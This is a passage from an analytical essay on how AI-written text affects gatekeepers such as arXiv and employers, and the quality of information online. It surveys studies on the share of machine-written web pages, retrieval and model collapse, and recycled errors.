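arXiv is a clear example of this congestion. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and moderators. The moderators, who decide whether a paper is fit to post, are volunteers.

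The website allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough, but says many submissions now fall short. Some are "thin papers of narrow scope", and others split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, papers by careful authors can wait days or weeks.

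From 1 October 2026, each submitter may send up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap. Before AI, the time needed to write a paper kept most people well below such a limit, and moderators had to restrain only the few who exceeded it.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with an average rise of about 3% a month over the previous two years, when submissions doubled. The cap had no visible effect on the total in its first month, though the total might have been higher without it. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

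The total is also a poor test of the policy. If a few authors cause most of the trouble, limiting them could free a lot of the moderators' time even as everyone else's submissions keep growing. A better test would be whether papers by careful authors now appear sooner.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap on principle, because it makes the amount of science that enters the record each month depend on how much time volunteers have. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. Researchers who run automated analyses overnight can get results in days instead of months, and Avasthi considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the answers. Avasthi had Claude organise the objections into a blog post, challenged and revised the draft, and disclosed this at the top of the post.

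Avasthi's complaint is valid for productive, careful researchers, because the cap treats them the same as careless ones. But without a cap, their papers would wait behind everyone else's. More moderators or better checking tools would help both groups, and the website's operators say they will use the time to improve their tools.

Other gatekeepers have used blunter methods. SocArXiv, a similar website for social science, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that this was partly to ease the pressure on moderators and partly to gain time to write a policy. When curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws, it removed a reason to send weak reports, but honest researchers lost the payment too.

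### When fluency was an unfair filter

Prose quality was never a fair test of ability for people who write in a second language or had little schooling. An excellent engineer who writes awkward English can look worse than a mediocre one who writes well. AI can therefore make a text more informative by correcting language that hid the writer's ability.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, express this in a simple equation. In slightly simplified notation, the quality of an application or business pitch is

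*s* = *a* + *k* + *g* + noise

where *a* is the writer's effort, *k* is their expertise and *g* is the improvement they get from AI. If novices gain more from AI than experts, the pitches become harder to tell apart. Even if *g* is unrelated to expertise, it adds another difference that tells the reader nothing about ability. But if experts gain much more than novices, their pitches stand out more clearly than before. Some invented scores out of ten show both possibilities.

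| Writers | Expert without AI | Novice without AI | Expert with AI | Novice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 8 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Second language | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The gap between experts and novices shrinks from three points to one among the first-language writers and grows from one to three among the others.

In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors guessed how expert the writers were. AI raised the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts significantly more than novices, and the evaluators' judgements became more accurate.

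The spelling tool that van Inwegen and colleagues tested did not seem to disguise poor workers, but a tool that writes the whole letter might. Spelling shows little about whether someone can build a website, so correcting it hides almost nothing about their ability. A letter that discussed the details of the job used to show that the applicant understood them, but an applicant who doesn't understand them can now generate such a letter.

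### What can replace good prose, and who pays for it

Readers who stop trusting prose look for evidence that is harder to fake. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between an applicant's reputation score and a reply from the employer rose by 22% after the AI tool arrived. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of the people who applied for jobs after ChatGPT's release had never won one on the site, though they sent only about a fifth of the applications. A good letter was one of their few ways to make up for having no track record.

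Recommendations have a similar drawback. Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from someone who already posts there, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. A doctoral student at a large university can ask a supervisor, but a capable researcher who works alone, or in a country with few established authors, may have nobody to ask. These are often the same researchers whom AI had just helped to write better English.

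Testing people directly is fairer but takes more of the evaluator's time. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of how people acquire elite skills, argues that assessments which prohibit AI may restore the value of a signal. Vaccari gives the example of a supervised work trial. When candidates in the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues could use ChatGPT, evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, rose by 6% to 9%. The number of applicants makes direct testing difficult. The average coding job on Freelancer.com attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so a half-hour trial for everyone would take more than 31 hours, for a job that pays about $100. Employers have to reject most applicants before testing anyone, and they used the letter to do that.

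A fee for each submission would discourage people from sending hundreds of texts in the hope that one succeeds. But a $10 fee would be an obstacle for a poor tenant, even though it is trivial for a company, so fees suit journals and competitions better than public bodies that have to hear everyone. A public body could refund the fee for genuine complaints, but someone would still have to decide which ones were genuine.

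Readers who need facts more than evidence of ability can stop asking for prose. A housing office, for example, could take repair requests on a form with spaces for the address, the fault, the date it began and a photograph. A tenant with poor English could fill it in about as well as one who writes well, and staff could sort the answers without reading through polite introductions. Unusual problems would still need a letter, but staff would have fewer letters to read and more time for each.

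## Effects on the accuracy and variety of what is online

A published page can affect people who never open it, because search engines, AI assistants and the developers of new models all draw on it, whereas a letter mostly burdens the office that receives it. Premise 4 requires the page's effects on everyone else to be small, and that depends on what happens to the quality of information online.

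Researchers can measure four parts of information quality. Accuracy is the share of claims that are true. Variety is how much pages differ in what they tell readers. Traceability is whether a reader can follow a claim back to its source. Findability is how easily a searcher can find a good page. Machine-written text can reduce one of these without affecting the others. For example, a thousand accurate summaries of the same lecture would make the best one harder to find without making the web less accurate.

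### How much of the web is machine-written

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Researchers who run samples of web pages through AI detectors have measured lower shares, ranging from 10% to 50%.

Three of the studies cover new material. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples new websites from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole sites. The other two, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), cover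 all pages, old and new.

| Study | Sample | What counts as AI text | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles | Most of the article is AI-written or AI-assisted | 50% of new articles, early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages from 33 monthly samples | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% of new websites, mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English-language sites | Most of the site's prose is machine-written | 20.9% of new sites, early 2026 |
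| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages | AI-generated or AI-edited | About 24% of all pages, August 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Almost 500,000 English pages | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% of all pages, July 2026 |

The age of the pages counted explains much of the range in estimates of AI-written text online. Many pages are older than ChatGPT, and when Pew counted only pages published since its release, the share rose from 10% to over a third. The threshold also matters, because a site where a model writes a third of the posts adds to the count of AI-written articles but not to the count of mostly AI-written sites.

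Detectors also make mistakes. He and Govindan used a free detector that misses text from the newest models, so they treat their figure as a minimum. Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false alarms and missed AI text. To measure these errors, they ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a false alarm, and on texts known to be AI-written. The correction is less certain outside English, where their main detector caught only 36% of the AI text in tests.

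The gap between Pew's estimate and that of Visokay and colleagues is puzzling, because both took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and both used a detector called Open Pangram. For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%, more than three times Pew's 10%. In tests, the detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text, but correcting for the text it missed would raise Pew's figure only to about 14%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text, and they seem to have set the detector to flag pages more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of their English pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% of Pew's. The safest reading is that AI wrote or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages.

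In Graphite's data, the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before 2025. Both can be right, because the overall share can rise while the share of new pages stays the same. If new pages replace a tenth of the web each year and a model writes half of them, the overall share rises by up to five points a year. This doesn't explain why the rise has sped up, which may be due to pages that Graphite left out, such as those on which small businesses describe their services.

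### What people are likely to see

A page that nobody visits does little harm, so the share of text that people read matters more than the share that exists. None of these studies measured visits. Visokay and colleagues came closest by grouping websites according to how many other well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked group, which includes the European Union and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

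Search engines can still lead people to the machine-written sites. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles. In 43.8% of these searches, at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. Bing ranked such sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

AI assistants also use machine-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found a higher share, 42.7%, among the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026. Most of their questions were about the best product, business or place, and marketers write many pages to influence those answers. For more general questions,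 the share was 27.5%.

Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which reports elsewhere that AI-generated articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT". Druck and Smith's figures make this hard to accept for ChatGPT. People probably see less machine-written text than the totals for new articles suggest, but they see a good deal of it.

### What has happened to accuracy, variety and links

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web changed as AI text spread. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they measured the share of AI text in their sample and several features of the pages, then checked whether those features rose and fell with that share.

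To measure variety, the researchers used software that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were. Pages were also more similar overall in months with more AI text. The tone became more positive, and the average score for positive sentiment was 0.70 for AI sites and 0.34 for the rest.

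The 33% difference in similarity is small in absolute terms. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average was 0.070 for AI sites and 0.053 for the others, so two randomly chosen AI sites still had very little in common. Some of the difference may also come from who uses AI. In the Common Crawl sample studied by He and Govindan, about 80% of mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. Commercial sites in the same trade, such as two plumbers' websites, tend to be similar and cheerful whoever writes them. A fairer test would compare AI and human pages on the same subject.

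A model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. The share of claims they found to be false did not detectably rise with the share of AI text. The number of links per 1,000 words did not fall either, which is some reassurance that readers can still trace claims to their sources. Most Americans in the accompanying survey expected both accuracy and linking to get worse. In addition, 83% thought that individual writing styles were disappearing, but the researchers found no significant loss of stylistic variety.

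These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation below about 0.34 would not have counted as significant, so the study could have missed a moderate decline. Even if the error rate is steady, the total number of false claims rises as the number of pages grows. The study also did not count a claim as false when the fact-checkers could find no good evidence about it, so the test is least informative about obscure subjects, where machine-written text most often has no human alternative.

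Counting links has a similar weakness, because a page can have many links that don't support its claims. The study also can't detect empty text, which contains few claims to check. Its results do make it unlikely that AI text had filled the web with falsehoods by mid-2025.

### Model collapse

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so machine-written pages may also affect future models. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, quality and variety can decline, a problem called model collapse.

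Druck and Smith use a die to explain how variety is lost. If a fair die is rolled ten times and a new die is weighted to match the results, the new die can never roll a number that didn't come up. About 73% of such samples are missing at least one number. If each new die is made from rolls of the last one, eventually the die always lands on the same number. In a language model, the missing numbers correspond to rare words, unusual opinions and facts that few pages mention. Shumailov and colleagues showed this effect in language models in 2024. The models' text became less varied and eventually stopped resembling the original training data.

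The die loses its numbers because each round discards the earlier rolls. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with a process that keeps all the earlier data and adds the new output to it. In a simple mathematical model, if *E* is the error of the first generation, the error after *n* generations is

*nE* when synthetic data replace the earlier data, and

at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)*E* when they are added to it.

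After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and no more than 1.55 times in the second. In the second case, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), named after this limit, studies the same process in a wider range of models. Developers don't need to know which texts humans wrote, as long as they keep the originals.

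*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) requires later models to stay close to the first one, which is a stricter standard than a limit on the error. It calculates that the amount of synthetic data must then be exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. *Position* (2025) points out that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things. A model that avoids runaway error can still lose some variety.

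The web is closer to the case where data accumulate, because archives keep pages people wrote before 2022 and people still write new ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that newly collected human data prevent collapse if given enough weight in the mixture. This protection is weaker for small languages. Developers have few human-written texts to keep where machine translation has produced much of the available text, as in the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

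Evidence from real models is less clear than the mathematics. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) objects that earlier proofs follow a single chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before, while thousands of real models share the same web text. *Dream machine* (2026) calls the published evidence "mixed" on whether recent models have become blander. The risk of model collapse is therefore a poor reason to oppose an individual machine-written page, at least in a widely used language.

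But old archives can't supply new knowledge. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks what will sustain the models if people stop producing knowledge independently of them. By this standard, a clumsy AI-written post about an analyst's own finding is useful because the finding is new. An essay generated from one sentence, like Poy's on Argentine labour, adds nothing the model didn't already have.

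### When AI answers draw on AI-written pages

Variety can also shrink without any new training. Many AI assistants search the web and give the model the pages they find, so a page can influence answers soon after publication.

Druck and Smith simulated what happens when the model itself writes those pages. In one version, a model used ordinary web pages to answer a question ten times, such as who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch. The researchers then had it expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the pages with that article, and asked again. At first the ten answers named different people. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half of the original answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was no longer named.

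In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, the ten answers ended up naming the same things or saying essentially the same thing. When the researchers repeated the Twitch question, the answers ended up with different names each time, so they were not converging on the best choice.

In the most realistic version, the original human pages stayed available and competed with the model's articles in a search, but the answers to about three-quarters of the questions still collapsed. The models cited their own articles more often than expected from the number of articles, even after the researchers allowed for quality. However, nobody added new human pages during the simulations, and each model read no other model's articles, while the real web contains the work of many models and people. The experiment shows how answers could narrow, but it can't predict how far they will.

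Accuracy can stay steady while variety falls. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions with ten real web pages each and gradually added 20 pages per question, which a cheap model had written by combining the real ones. The synthetic pages then made up two-thirds of the collection but about 80% of the top ten search results. The share of correct answers stayed between 68% and 71%.

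The correct answer appeared in 67% of the synthetic pages and 52% of the real ones. This supports the defenders of machine-written text, since a page that combines several sources can be more useful than any one of them. But a reader who sees ten such results may think that ten authors looked into the question, when all ten pages rework the same material.

### How an error can seem confirmed

Suppose a website publishes an unchecked summary of Dr Nguyen's lecture that says "The drug slows the disease" but leaves out the qualification that it may have done so in one small trial. Another site's model uses the summary to write an article about treatments, and an AI assistant then cites both pages together. A careful patient who compares the two sources will find that they agree, because one was based on the other.

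Two sources that agree are more reassuring than one only if they are independent. If two people summarise the recording separately and each has a 10% chance of making this mistake, both make it 1% of the time. If the second page copies the first, the chance that both are wrong is still 10%, so the patient learns nothing from their agreement. The first site may later correct its summary, but the copy will probably stay uncorrected.

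This is a failure of traceability more than of accuracy, because a link from each page to the recording would let the patient discover the problem. The studies of search results and citations show that the steps needed for false confirmation occur, but they don't track a particular mistake from page to page, so nobody knows how common it is.

Yu and colleagues tested a related danger by adding pages with deliberately false details. Even when these made up two-thirds of the collection, they received no more than 0.5% of the citations in the model's answers. This is encouraging, but each question also had ten real pages that could contradict the false ones. For a neglected lecture, the faulty summary and its copies may be the only text available. Recycled errors are hardest to catch when no other text exists, which is also when the "better than nothing" argument is strongest.

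### Making paywalled research easier to find

Wheeler points out that AI research tools miss paywalled papers. This suggests that an open post could have an external benefit, by bringing a finding to people who would never have searched for the author's blog. Allaham and Diakopoulos observed many websites that AI search tools cite only rarely, so a small blog may have a chance of being cited. They also mention research that found reputable news sites were more likely than misinformation sites to block the programs that collect text for AI. If good sources are missing from AI search, an accurate open page is more useful.

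Other writers are already producing text that suits machines, whether or not they intend to. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They measured how much a listing's text helped predict whether an AI model would select the product. After ChatGPT's release, this predictive value rose by over 40% of the maximum possible increase, while the listings became little or no more informative to people. Listings with more predictive text also had more reviews, a rough measure of sales, though the study can't show that the wording caused the difference.

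This makes Wheeler's argument more plausible but also shows its weakness. An assistant that can find an honest post about a criminology paper can just as easily find a seller's flattering description or a post that exaggerates the paper's results. The benefit depends on the author checking the text, as Wheeler requires, and linking to the paper so that readers with access can verify the claim.

A paper's findings may be available online even if no one publishes an AI-written post about them. Most journals let anyone read a paper's abstract, and many allow the author to put a free copy of the manuscript online. A free copy gives AI tools the full evidence, without the risk that a summary misreports it. A post adds more when the author can't share the paper or when the abstract is too technical for the people who need the finding.

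### Labels, ranking and search indexes

Labels could help readers and search engines judge how cautiously to treat machine-written text, but there is no good evidence yet that they improve the web as a whole. Readers also tend to rate labelled work lower, which puts writers who label honestly at a disadvantage. Search engines could apply labels themselves, but detectors have trouble keeping up with changes in AI tools. In September 2026 the website builder Wix changed its AI tool, and He and Govindan's system then failed to identify any of 67 new sites made with it. A commercial detector identified them all, but using it on the whole sample would have cost over 300 times as much.

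False alarms are another problem. If 5% of sites are mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one in six flags is wrong, even if the detector catches every machine-written site. Dolezal and colleagues would prefer technical proof that a person wrote a text, and search rankings that reward variety, but they did not test either.

The evidence for ranking is stronger, at least for accuracy. In tests by Yu and colleagues, deliberately false pages took about 19% of the top ten places when a standard keyword-based method ranked the pages, and less than 0.1% when a language model did. But the language model also gave about 80% of the places to the polished synthetic pages. Ranking can therefore keep out many false pages, but it may not preserve variety. Running a language model on every search also costs much more than using a keyword-based method.

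Ranking may also affect how much people publish. Graphite suspects that the share of AI articles stopped growing because companies found that such articles did badly in search results. However, Bing treats machine-written sites almost the same as others, which is a reason to doubt this explanation.

A site owner can also ask search engines not to list a page. An automatic lecture summary could then appear beside the recording, where viewers can check it, without competing with better pages in search results. Other sites would be less likely to copy its mistakes. No study here has measured the effect, and people who don't know that the lecture exists couldn't find the summary by searching. The method suits minutes and summaries that readers reach through the original source, but not Wheeler's posts or the village bus guide, which are useful only if strangers can find them.
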